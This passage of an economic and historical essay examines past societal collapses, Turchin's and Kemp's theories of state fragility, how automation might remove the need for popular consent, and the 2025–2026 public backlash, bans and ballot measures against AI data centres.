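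Tainter's main example was the Western Roman Empire. At first, plunder paid for conquest, and in 167 BC Rome could stop collecting a direct tax from its citizens in Italy. Once expansion slowed, the empire had to pay for its army and officials mostly out of each year's harvests. Emperors covered shortfalls by putting less silver in the coins. The denarius was almost pure silver under Augustus, but by about AD 270 the main silver coin contained less than 5% silver. Later emperors raised taxes and enlarged the army and administration. Some farmers abandoned their land, and when Rome lost rich provinces such as North Africa, it lost the revenue it needed to defend the rest.

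Rome's fall was severe in some places and slight in others. The population of the city of Rome fell from about one million to 30,000. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 who grows up with coins, soldiers and prosperous market towns, all of which are gone by the time she is sixty. An aristocrat in southern France over the same period might have noticed little change except in who collected his taxes. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins found that good pottery and tiled roofs became rare in much of the West, which suggests that ordinary people lost goods too.

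The eastern half of the empire had the same laws and much the same administration as the western half, yet it survived until 1453, which is hard for Tainter to explain. The east also had richer provinces and a better-protected capital, so high costs alone may not have decided the outcome. Other historians put more weight on invasion, civil war, disease or a changing climate, and in 1984 Alexander Demandt listed 210 causes that writers had proposed for Rome's fall. Turmoil among rulers is also a poor sign of economic collapse. *Power laws in the Roman Empire* cites a count in which 43 of 69 emperors died violently, but the empire continued after nearly all of those deaths.

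### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union had an industrial economy, and its decline is better measured. It had enormous reserves of oil, gas and coal, so it didn't run out of resources. But by the 1980s its planners were putting more and more investment into projects that added little output. The price of oil, a major export, fell by about half in 1986. The economist Yegor Gaidar, who later led Russia's market reforms, argued that this left the government without enough foreign currency to buy grain. Political reform also weakened the Communist Party and the central planners before markets could take over from the planners. By 1991 several republics were keeping taxes that the central government needed, and in December the union dissolved.

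Russia's output fell by roughly 40% between 1990 and 1998 and didn't return to its 1990 level until around 2007. Ukraine's fell by about 60% and still hadn't recovered when Russia invaded in 2022. Russian men's life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. An economic collapse is usually defined as a loss that lasts at least a generation. Ukraine's decline meets that definition, but Russia's, though as sudden, was probably too short.

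The economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer attributed part of the fall in output to the loss of coordination. A Soviet factory often had only one supplier for each part. If a tractor needs parts from 20 suppliers and each delivers on time 95% of the time, all the parts arrive together only 36% of the time. In a well-developed market, the factory could have turned to other suppliers, but there were few in 1992. Output could therefore fall sharply even though the workers, machines and raw materials were still there.

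Output fell deeply, but the official figures probably exaggerate the loss. They missed much of the new private trade, and Soviet output had included weapons and shoddy goods that few people wanted. Russia's electricity use fell by only about a quarter. Many people, however, lost more than the fall in total output suggests, because the rich took a larger share of income. Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman estimate that the richest tenth of Russians increased their share from less than 25% to more than 45% by 1996. If total income fell from 100 to 60, the other nine-tenths' income fell from about 75 to 33.

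### Hardship and surplus elites

Peter Turchin, who began as an ecologist, has tried to measure the pressures that precede such crises. In his theory, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, wages fall behind the rest of the economy when labour is plentiful, and ordinary people become poorer. Employers and landowners gain, so more people become rich or well educated and expect positions of power. The number of those positions hardly grows, and some of the disappointed candidates turn against the government. Meanwhile, the state's debts rise and people trust it less.

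Turchin combines these pressures in a political stress index:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD.

Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) rises when wages fall relative to output per person, and when more people are young or live in cities. Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) rises when there are more elite members per government post and their relative incomes fall. State fiscal distress (SFD) is public debt relative to GDP multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The index is the product of these three measures, so if each rises by half, the index becomes about 3.4 times as large.

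For the United States, Turchin also uses simpler indicators, such as the number of households worth more than $10 million after adjusting for inflation, which rose from 66,000 in 1983 to 693,000 in 2019. In 2010 he forecast growing instability in the United States and Western Europe over the next decade. The mass protests of 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 fit that forecast, but one successful forecast is limited evidence. He forecast unrest rather than economic collapse, and American output recovered quickly from the pandemic.

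Critics question how freely Turchin can choose his indicators, since a researcher who knows when a crisis happened can look for numbers that rose beforehand. Nothing in the theory shows that multiplying the three pressures is better than adding them. He had earlier described peaks of American violence about every fifty years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, but there was none around 1820. Data on older societies are also hard to interpret. *Nature* retracted a 2019 paper that Turchin co-wrote on the origins of religion after critics showed that its conclusions depended on how the researchers had treated missing records.

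*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* applies a similar theory in a simulation of farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. About 30% of the simulated states, including all the largest empires, fall to this kind of internal crisis, and neighbours annex the rest. States that form after an earlier crisis last only about 200 years, because they start with larger populations and so run out of elite positions sooner. The simulation assumes this mechanism, so it can show that the theory fits the broad pattern of history but not that surplus elites caused any particular fall.

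### Kemp's Goliaths

Luke Kemp puts more weight on domination. He uses "Goliath" for a set of hierarchies in which some people control the energy and labour of others through authority and violence. He argues that Goliaths create the conditions for their own fall. His publisher, Penguin, summarises the causes as inequality, exploitative institutions, corruption and over-expansion, and claims they brought down these societies "in every case".

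Kemp also argues that collapse often helped ordinary people. After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up around 2181 BC, surviving texts described famine and disorder. But the tombs of people outside the elite became richer and more common, and one text includes the complaint that poor men now had beds and tombs of their own. A decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, infant mortality was 24% lower and extreme poverty almost 20% lower. This is close to the opposite of human dispossession, since a state lost power while many of its people became better off. However, Somalia's old government was a brutal dictatorship already fighting several rebel groups, so almost any later period might look better.

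The theory explains why unequal states might be fragile, but not why one falls and another survives. Ikenberry's review, *Goliath's Curse* (2026), lists Kemp's common factors as territorial overreach, inequality, corruption, environmental damage and poor leadership. Nearly every large state has had some of these for most of its history. To test the theory, researchers would need to compare states that fell with similar ones that didn't. There is also very little evidence about ordinary people. According to Peace Magazine's *Goliath's Curse* (2026), Kemp accepts that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record.

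### Whether states weaken with age

If inequality or complexity builds up over time, older states should fall more often than young ones. Researchers test this with survival analysis, which doctors use to study the risk of death. If 10 of 100 states end within their first fifty years, the risk for that period is 10%. If 18 of the remaining 90 end in the next fifty, the risk has doubled to 20%.

In an early study of 42 ancient empires, Samuel Arbesman found that the risk of an empire ending stayed constant, so it was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. But in *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), which used a larger main dataset of 324 premodern states, Marten Scheffer, Kemp and their colleagues found that the risk rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), a second database of 291 states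 gave similar results.

One possible explanation is that older societies recover more slowly from shocks. The Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest had crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the last. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, archaeologist and study co-author Tim Kohler says that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. The statistics fit this explanation, but they don't show whether inequality, environmental damage or something else raises the risk.

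The pattern isn't universal. *Cliophysics*, a study of African political systems, finds that in some countries the risk of regime change starts high, stays level for a time and then rises again, while other countries follow different patterns. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve of rise, peak and decline to the territory of several empires. But a curve that fits empires that have already fallen is weak evidence of when an existing state will fall.

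A state can end without a wider collapse. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an entry may end with the breakdown of a whole society, a change in the form of government, or a coup that only replaces the rulers. In his book, he puts the average lifespan of a state at 326 years, and of the very largest empires at 155. If the risk were constant, these averages would imply a 9% chance of a state ending within thirty years, and 18% for a very large empire. The chance of economic collapse would be much lower, since most of these states didn't end in a wider collapse.

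### What applies to a machine-run economy

Researchers usually choose these cases because something dramatic happened, so nobody can use them to calculate how often scarcity leads to collapse. Successful responses like Japan's attract less attention and leave no ruins to study. If 100 societies faced severe shortages and ten collapsed, readers of a book about those ten would learn little about the odds of collapse. Kemp makes a similar complaint about the five past cases he attributes to Diamond's book, four of which were small, isolated communities.

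The resource cases also took place inside larger economies or on isolated islands. Newfoundland had Canada to support it, and Nauru had Australia. The world couldn't draw on outside aid, but it has many more materials and technologies than one island, and so more ways to replace what runs out. People in all these places eventually saw signs of depletion, such as falling catches and empty hillsides. Whether the signs came early enough depended on who measured the resource and whether people could manage with less of it.

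Labour is the largest difference between these past cases and an economy with advanced AI. About 90% of people in the Roman Empire were rural farmers, and the state took its food and revenue from them, so it lost both if they fled or died. HANDY's equations suggest that machines would remove this weakness but leave people more exposed to a collapse. After an ancient state fell, many people could keep farming, but most people today live in cities and depend on others for food.

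Turchin's theory might apply best to the years before machines do nearly all the work. If AI replaced both ordinary workers and graduates, wages would fall and more educated people would compete for fewer good positions. A government that relied on income taxes could also go into debt. All three parts of his index would then rise while the economy still needed many human workers.

Of these cases, the Soviet one is the closest in technology to a machine-run economy and the least dependent on scarcity. A machine-run economy would also rely on long chains of specialised suppliers, and a failure of the software, payments or laws connecting them could stop production even when energy and materials were plentiful. Machines might find new suppliers much faster than Soviet managers did, unless the same failure had also disabled the machines.

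## Whether an economy can fail because people withdraw consent

The Soviet economy broke down partly because republics and factory managers stopped cooperating with the central government. Every economy depends on such cooperation. If most people lost their incomes to automation, they might bring production down by refusing to cooperate, or machines might keep producing without them.

### What consent does

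A deed to a warehouse has value because courts enforce it and most people leave the warehouse alone. England and Wales have about one police officer for every 400 residents, which is enough to deal with some thieves but not a population that no longer respects property. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even the most basic work of government relies on people complying voluntarily most of the time.

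The IRS estimates that people report about 99% of their wages when employers withhold the tax, but only about 45% of income that nobody else reports to the government. Consent to taxation therefore depends partly on how taxes are collected, and wages are the easiest income to tax. If machines replaced most paid workers, governments would have to collect more from the companies that owned the machines.

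Production also needs employees who work with some care, towns that permit new power lines, and streets calm enough for lorries to get through. People can cooperate in these ways without approving of the economic system, just as someone who hates the tax system still supports it by paying every year.

### How people withdraw it

Votes usually change who gets what. A government elected by people who have lost their jobs can tax companies and pay out the money, and total output may hardly change. But voters can also reduce output. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that Britain's decision to leave the European Union had reduced its output by 6% to 8% by 2025. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a completed nuclear power station, and it has never run.

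Strikes stop production directly. In May 1968, around 10 million people in France stopped work. Output fell by 5.3% in the second quarter but rose by 8% in the third, so the economy lost very little. The minimum wage went up by about a third, and the strikers won a larger share of the economy's output.

People can also refuse to pay or to give permission. In 1990 millions of people in Britain didn't pay a new flat-rate local tax, and within a year the government announced plans to scrap it. Scrapping the tax mainly moved the burden from one group to another. Refusing a permit for a mine or power line can hold back growth for years, but existing production continues.

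Sabotage takes far fewer people. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 large transformers at a substation in California, but grid operators rerouted the power and avoided a major blackout. A machine-run economy would have many such weak points, along with machines to guard and repair them.

Revolt does the most damage, mainly when it turns into war. Paul Collier estimated that civil war reduces the growth of output per person by 2.2 percentage points a year, so fifteen years of war would leave a country almost 30% poorer than it would have been. Syria's output fell by more than half in the decade after the government attacked protesters in 2011 and civil war followed. Ordinary unrest does much less damage. Metodij Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues at the IMF found that output was about 1% lower a year and a half after a major outbreak.

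### When rulers give way

Rulers can often avoid a revolt by making concessions first. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that nineteenth-century elites gave ordinary people the vote to prevent revolution. Revolution in one country could also prompt concessions in another. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

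*A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000) models a society in which a rich elite rules a poor majority that can revolt. A revolt destroys part of one period's income but gives the poor a permanent share of the country's property. The poor are most likely to revolt in a recession, when they have less income to lose.

Suppose a country produces 100 units in a normal year and the poor receive 40. A revolt would stop production for a year but give the poor property worth 35 to them. In a normal year they would give up 40 to gain 35, so they don't revolt. In a slump that halves everyone's income, they would give up only 20, so they would gain by revolting unless the elite offers them at least 15.

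But high taxes disrupt production, so the elite may be able to raise only 10 that year. The elite could promise more later, but the poor have little reason to believe it, because they will no longer pose a threat when the slump ends. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they are the majority and can then set taxes in good years as well as bad ones.

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolt disrupts production for only one period, so their model can't show whether it would lead to a lasting collapse. They also assume that a revolt always succeeds if enough of the poor join in, and that nobody stays at home hoping others will take the risk. Advanced AI makes guaranteed success harder to accept. If the revolt has a probability p of success, it pays only when

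p × gain > income lost.

In the slump, p would have to be above 57%. If machines took most of the jobs and the poor received only 5 units a year, a 15% chance of success would be enough to make revolt worthwhile. But if automated police reduced that chance to 5%, the poor would not revolt despite having almost nothing to lose, and the elite would have no reason to offer them anything. The formula leaves out the risk of death or prison, which would make people even less likely to revolt.

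In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite can also take the vote back through a coup, which destroys part of that period's income. If democratic taxes would cost the elite 30 units of income over the coming years and a coup would cost it 40, democracy survives. If machines kept working through the coup, so that the elite lost only 5, it would gain by ending democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson didn't consider machines, but their reasoning implies that automation could weaken voting rights that people already have.

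### Threshing machines, robots and budget cuts

Some of the best evidence that machines can cause unrest comes from English farming. Threshing (beating grain out of its husks) provided up to half of farm labourers' winter income. Horse-powered threshing machines raised output per worker about fivefold. Between 1830 and 1832, labourers and craftsmen took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking. These became known as the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the made-up name used to sign threatening letters to farmers.

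*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to locate threshing machines, then compared their locations with those of riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. Nearly three quarters of the parishes with machines had no riots, even in the largest wave of unrest in English history.

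The comparison alone can't prove that the machines caused the riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in the 1830s, but they had not had more riots than other parishes in earlier decades.

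By this method, each recorded machine led to about 6.5 extra riots. The true effect of a single machine was probably much smaller, because the records missed most machines. Only 11% of the parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertisements mentioning one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect is nearer 0.7 riots per machine.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. Workers in a machine-run economy would have no other work to look for. The riots were also worse where landowners had fenced off common land, because labourers there had fewer ways to live without wages.

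Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army suppressed the riots and judges passed 252 death sentences, of which the government carried out 19. Britain's total output continued to grow over the decade, but the rioters may have slowed the spread of machines. The working-paper version of Voth and Caprettini's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised in 2019) reports that parishes at an average distance from a riot later adopted 42% more labour-saving machinery than parishes that had one, and had a third more inventors. The published article leaves out these results, so they deserve more caution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck have argued that the riots also helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. That effect would largely fit Acemoglu and Robinson's theory.

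In the United States, people who lost out to machines already had the vote. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found more support for Donald Trump in 2016 in local labour markets where industry had been more exposed to robots, even after allowing for imports and offshoring. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin if that exposure hadn't grown in the years just before the election. According to Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018), she would then have won the electoral college by 278 to 260 instead of losing it by 306 to 232.

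Fewer than 80,000 votes decided those three states, so even a small effect from robots could have changed the result. It is hard to be sure robots had an effect, because places with many robots also have long industrial histories that shape how people vote. Either way, American output grew by about 2.5% in 2017 and 3% in 2018. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues estimated the net cost of the 2018 tariffs at 0.04% of GDP.

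Cuts to government support can also provoke unrest. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2011), Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in European countries from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.5 incidents in years when public spending rose. The average was nearly 2 when governments cut spending by at least 1% of GDP, and more than 3 when they cut it by at least 5%.

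Ponticelli and Voth didn't measure how the unrest affected output. The Greek crisis shows why that is difficult. Greece lost about a quarter of its output between 2008 and 2013 and had frequent general strikes, but most of the loss came from the debt crisis and the budget cuts that people were striking against. The state collected taxes and held elections throughout.

### Whether machines make consent unnecessary

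These studies support part of the prediction by Karl Marx, John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief that technological unemployment would cause political instability. Turchin's theory of unrest also suggests that it would. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) argues that societies would have to renegotiate a social contract based on work. But when unrest has won concessions in the past, rulers usually still needed the protesters.

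Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove that need. In their account, governments and markets serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Governments and companies also depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, so a government or company that treats people too badly eventually damages itself. In the United States, for example, wages and other payments to workers make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

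AI would weaken both kinds of influence. Strikes would be less effective, and a government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to pay for schools. Automated soldiers might not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers sometimes do. AI surveillance could also let a government break up protests before they grew. Kulveit and his colleagues note that past societies eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, and that machine workers would remove this limit, which HANDY's equations also suggest.

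They also doubt that government payments would be a lasting solution. If people lived on payments funded by AI companies, they would depend on the government for food and rent, but the government would no longer need their taxes.

Public pensions are evidence against this argument. Most pensioners neither work nor serve in the army, and many pay little tax, yet rich countries spend around 8% of GDP on their pensions. Votes therefore bring people income even when employers don't need their work. But pensioners paid taxes in the past, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to receive them. No democracy has yet supported nearly all its citizens this way.

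A closely related argument, the "intelligence curse", compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil revenue can gain little from educating their citizens, so many neglect them. Governments and companies that lived on AI would have a similar reason to stop investing in people. Oil states at least have to prepare for their oil running out or losing its value, whereas AI systems would keep improving.

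### What happened in oil states

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Equatorial Guinea's output rose sharply after oil production began in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor, which is close to what the intelligence curse predicts.

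The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Left-wing rebels threatened Oman's rulers in the 1960s and 1970s, and Sultan Qaboos responded with clinics and schools as well as soldiers. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers across oil-rich countries provided more welfare when they faced movements that wanted to take over the central government. If machines made revolt hopeless, rulers would lose this reason to provide welfare.

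Norway did much better than either country. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. The government takes 78% of oil companies' profits and saves its oil revenue in a fund worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. It aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year on average, a discipline that Nauru's phosphate trust lacked. Norwegian voters have therefore kept control of a huge income that doesn't depend on their own work. But most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay substantial taxes, so we can't tell from Norway what would happen if a government had no use for its citizens.

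Larger studies reach different conclusions about how common the resource curse is. Michael Ross calculated in 2012 that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found that rising resource income generally didn't make them less democratic. Some oil states were autocracies before they had any oil, so simply comparing oil states with other states would be misleading.

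Iran is the strongest case against the idea that resource income makes rulers safe. In late 1978 oil workers went on strike against the Shah. By January 1979 the country's oil production had fallen by 4.8 million barrels a day, about 7% of the world's supply. The army soon declared itself neutral, and the monarchy fell in February. By 1988 income per person was about half its 1976 level. The population had grown by roughly half, so total output was down by about a quarter. Eight years of war with Iraq caused much of this decline.

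The Shah couldn't pump oil without workers or stay in power without soldiers. Machines might eventually replace both, but people outside an industry can still attack it. Militants in Nigeria used sabotage to win a share of the country's oil money without working in the industry. Their attacks subsided after 2009, when the government offered fighters an amnesty and monthly payments, and about 30,000 eventually took part. In 2016, a new wave of pipeline bombings helped to cut oil production from about 2.2 million barrels a day to 1.4 million.

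The Iranian case also suggests that an economy would be most vulnerable when it was only partly automated. At that stage, many people might have lost their incomes, but production would still need some human workers. If machines unload every ship but people repair the cranes, a few hundred mechanics can close the port by stopping work. As automation spreads, fewer people have this power, and those who do may be too well paid to risk their jobs for everyone else.

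### Workers as a brake on AI

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred want to use workers' anger, while it still has influence, to help prevent advanced AI from destroying humanity. They think this may require an enforceable international ban on research into the most powerful systems. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a serious accident might come too late or never happen, and that companies could dismiss a minor one as a fixable fault. Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss, and trade unions already have members and contacts in many countries.

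The plan depends on people losing their jobs quickly. If automation is gradual, some workers find new jobs and others blame themselves for not retraining, while governments can calm the rest with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that it might help, at least for a while, to speed up automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as universal basic income. They accept that this is "at the very least, ethically dubious".

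They also acknowledge that sudden unemployment could make more skilled people willing to misuse AI, and could bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban harder to agree. AI could also become dangerous before it took many jobs. They reply that developers need huge investments, which investors will stop providing unless companies can sell each generation of systems, so automation should spread before the most dangerous models arrive. That is uncertain, because investors may pay for years of research in the hope of later profits.

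Angry workers also may not blame the machines. Trump campaigned in 2016 against imports and immigration rather than robots, and still did better where robots were more common. The plan would also require some activists to promote automation while others gained workers' trust by opposing it. Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan could fail if people found out about it, and their journal article has already made it public.

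Workers have had more success with limited demands. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports along the American east and Gulf coasts for three days. They won a 62% pay rise over six years and, a few months later, protection against losing jobs to new machines. They won because the ports still needed them. A ban on frontier AI would be a much larger demand. It would slow growth, but existing production could continue if workers won the ban while people still did most of the work.

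## Public opposition to AI in 2025 and 2026

So far, people have withheld cooperation from AI mostly as neighbours of data centres and less often as workers. In 2025 and 2026 they packed planning meetings, voted for bans and elected politicians who promised to stop construction. Polls measure how many people share these objections, but construction figures are better evidence of whether the objections could hold back the economy.

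### Dislike of data centres and dislike of AI

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* gives the best-known figure. Between 2 and 18 March 2026, Gallup asked 1,000 American adults whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

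The measured level of opposition depends on how the question is asked. At almost the same time, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found only 49% opposed to new data centres in their area, in a survey that also let people say they neither supported nor opposed them. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition had risen to 61% when the centre repeated the question in June and July with 1,320 adults. Because the question was the same, the 12-point rise is better evidence than any single percentage.

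Opinions of AI itself hardly changed in those months. In the summer survey, 39% expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years, compared with 42% in the spring, and 68% still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users, but at least 60% of both groups opposed a local data centre.

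Opponents' reasons are mostly practical. Half of the opponents Gallup questioned in a follow-up survey mentioned the use of water, energy or other resources, and about a fifth mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,548 adults from July and August. Half of them called data centres mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January, while 24% called them mostly bad for local jobs.

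Some of this opposition is negotiable. *POLLING MEMO* (2026), from the clean energy campaign group Climate Power, found that voters favoured data centres powered by clean energy by 25 points, but that was in the winter, before opposition rose.

Many people also worry about jobs. In August 2025 a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults found 71% concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. That summer, a poll of 2,600 British adults for the Trades Union Congress found 51% worried about what AI would do to their own jobs. The two results are not directly comparable because the British question was more personal. A British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it.

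People in some other countries are less worried. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. About half of Americans and Italians said it did, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Trust in governments to regulate AI varied even more. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate it well, compared with 44% in the United States.

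The same divide appears over data centres. BizPac Review's *Americans really don't want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026) reports a survey by the polling company Public First in which 26% of Americans supported building more of them, as did about 30% of people in Britain, Germany and France. Support was 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. Companies that met resistance in America might find more support in countries such as India and Nigeria, although people who have never lived near a large data centre may change their minds once they do.

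Public meetings are a much poorer guide to opinion than any of these polls, because speakers select themselves. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 40% of 1,000 adults said they would consider signing a petition against a local data centre, while fewer than 10% would do anything to support one. If a town of 1,000 adults were evenly divided, and 40% of opponents but only 5% of supporters came to a meeting, the council would face 200 opponents and 25 supporters. A count of the comments would put opposition at 89%.

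Crowded meetings can still change decisions. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80. The council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the plans for the site, less than two weeks after residents first heard of the project.

### Strikes and contracts

Workers have mainly demanded a say in how employers use AI. American video-game performers went on strike in July 2024, largely over digital copies of their voices and movements, and stayed out for almost eleven months. The contract they approved in July 2025 requires employers to get a performer's consent before making a copy. Performers can also suspend that consent during a strike, so employers can't use the copies to replace them. This addresses the danger that automation will make strikes useless, but only for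 people whose particular voice or face the employer wants.

In January 2026 Hyundai's union in South Korea declared that not one humanoid robot could enter its factories without an agreement between the company and its workers. The union's members have a strong bargaining position for now because Hyundai still needs them to build cars. The dispute did not come close to reducing South Korea's output.

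### Bans, pauses and the November elections

Local governments have imposed most of the restrictions. By October 2026, more than 300 American cities, towns and counties had banned data centres permanently or temporarily, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, passed a ban by referendum.

States moved more cautiously. Maine's legislature passed a statewide data centre moratorium in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill. New York became the first state with a pause on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul stopped state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, about the average demand of 40,000 American homes. National Law Review's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* explains that the pause lasts until the state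 completes an environmental study. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but her order sets no deadline. The order exempts applications that were already complete and projects that need only local permits. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the affected projects at $10 billion. In a Siena poll a month before the order, reported in InfoCom's *Νέα Υόρκη* (2026), 46% of New York respondents thought a one-year pause would be good and 21% thought it would be bad.

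Texas had courted the industry, but Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, stopped approving new data-centre connections to the power grid while officials audited the state's energy supply. He still lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium. Six winning candidates for governor backed a moratorium, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*. They write for More Perfect Union, a media organisation that campaigns against corporate power, and argue that data centres played a large part in these victories. That is difficult to establish, because voters also usually turn against the president's party in midterm elections. In an NBC exit poll cited in Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in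 their vote for Congress.

The local ballot measures were more clear-cut. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 in ten states on 3 November, 40 of which went in favour of limits. The exception was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. Other trackers give slightly different totals because they include different measures, but none found more than a few defeats for the opponents.

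These results were less sweeping than they look. Many of the measures cap a data centre's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or last only for a fixed period such as 180 days. Despite its title, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found at least six outright bans. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on the local measures, 77% of them for restrictions. Each of the previous two midterms drew more than 100 million voters, so only about one voter in 400 voted on these measures. Those who did were also unusual, because people organise citizens' initiatives where they are already angry, and Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began that way.

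Outside the United States, restrictions have more often come from national authorities and concerned the electricity supply. Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of all electricity, largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin for several years. In December 2025, its regulator replaced that policy with a rule requiring new data centres to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand. According to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*, Scotland has frozen planning permission for the largest new data centres, and a new Danish law could put data centres last in the queue for grid connections. In South Korea, residents of the Geumcheon district of Seoul had protested against one project for 172 days by mid-August. Officials there now want developers to get the consent of most residents within 200 metres, even though the city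 has made AI data centres one of its main investment priorities.

### How much construction stopped

Several organisations count the projects that opponents have stopped, and their totals differ widely. Heatmap Pro, the research arm of a climate news company, reports the largest totals and counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition (Random Lengths News, *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026*, 2026). Relae's figure was about half of Heatmap Pro's for the same three months (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). Data Center Watch also counts projects that opponents only delayed. Jefferson Public Radio gives Data Center Watch's figures for early 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives those for the spring.

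| Tracker | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | January to September | Cancelled projects | $260 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | July to September | Cancelled projects | $130 billion |
| Relae | July to September | 16 stopped projects | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March | 75 blocked or delayed projects | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June | 45 blocked or delayed projects | $68 billion |

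Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost, so Heatmap Pro considers its total an underestimate. But the figures could also exaggerate the loss, because developers often propose several sites for a project they intend to build once, and a company that loses one site can move to another.

The cancelled projects would have taken years to build, so their $260 billion value doesn't represent a cut in one year's spending by technology companies. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion between them in 2026, and by October Heatmap expected the largest technology companies to spend over $800 billion. The cancellations equal 36% of the first figure, but that figure also includes spending around the world and on equipment in data centres that already have their permits.

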